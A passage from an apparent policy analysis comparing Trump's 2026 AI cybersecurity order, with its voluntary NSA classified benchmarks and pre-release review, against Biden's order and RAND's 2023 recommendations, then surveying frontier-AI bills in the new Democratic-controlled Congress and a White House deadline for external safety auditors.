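The order set up a voluntary system. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks and the government would manage a review period before a model's release. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The order also created a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and directed the attorney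 general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Biden's order required developers to report their own test results but gave officials no role in the tests. Participation under Trump's order is voluntary, but the government can examine a model itself before the public can use it. RAND helped write Biden's order, but Trump's is closer on this point to what Matheny and Alstott wanted in 2023.

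That resemblance is poor evidence of RAND's influence. Nothing in the 2026 order points to RAND in particular, and Mondaq offers a more obvious cause for the administration's change of course, the arrival of more capable frontier models. If a government that had campaigned against AI rules could reach this position by watching the technology, RAND's researchers could have changed their views in the same way.

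Classified benchmarks would also limit what outsiders can learn. RAND and METR planned to share Canary's test results with policymakers and other researchers, who could then criticise the methods. Only people with security clearances could criticise the methods of the NSA's tests. RAND has many cleared staff, so it could advise on the benchmarks, but it couldn't publish most of what it learned.

### The Congress elected in November

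Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, so Cruz will lose his chairmanship. Later in November, members of both parties formed a caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

By early December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

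- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy
- the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff
- a revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill goes furthest, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

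The power to block a model was the main thing Biden's order lacked compared with Alstott's 2023 testimony. Schiff's bill would also restore licences, which RAND's leaders had supported in 2023 and Mitre had left out in 2025. RAND could now return to its old recommendations without seeming to oppose everyone in Washington. Whether it does would help test the adaptation explanation, because a researcher who had stopped believing in licences would have no reason to support them again just because Congress did.

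The White House was moving in the same direction. The SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Alstott had asked for independent assessors in 2023, and RAND and METR had since used philanthropic money to build the necessary skills through Canary. But auditors hired by developers depend on them for fees, and Canary's donors had funded it to avoid that kind of commercial pressure.
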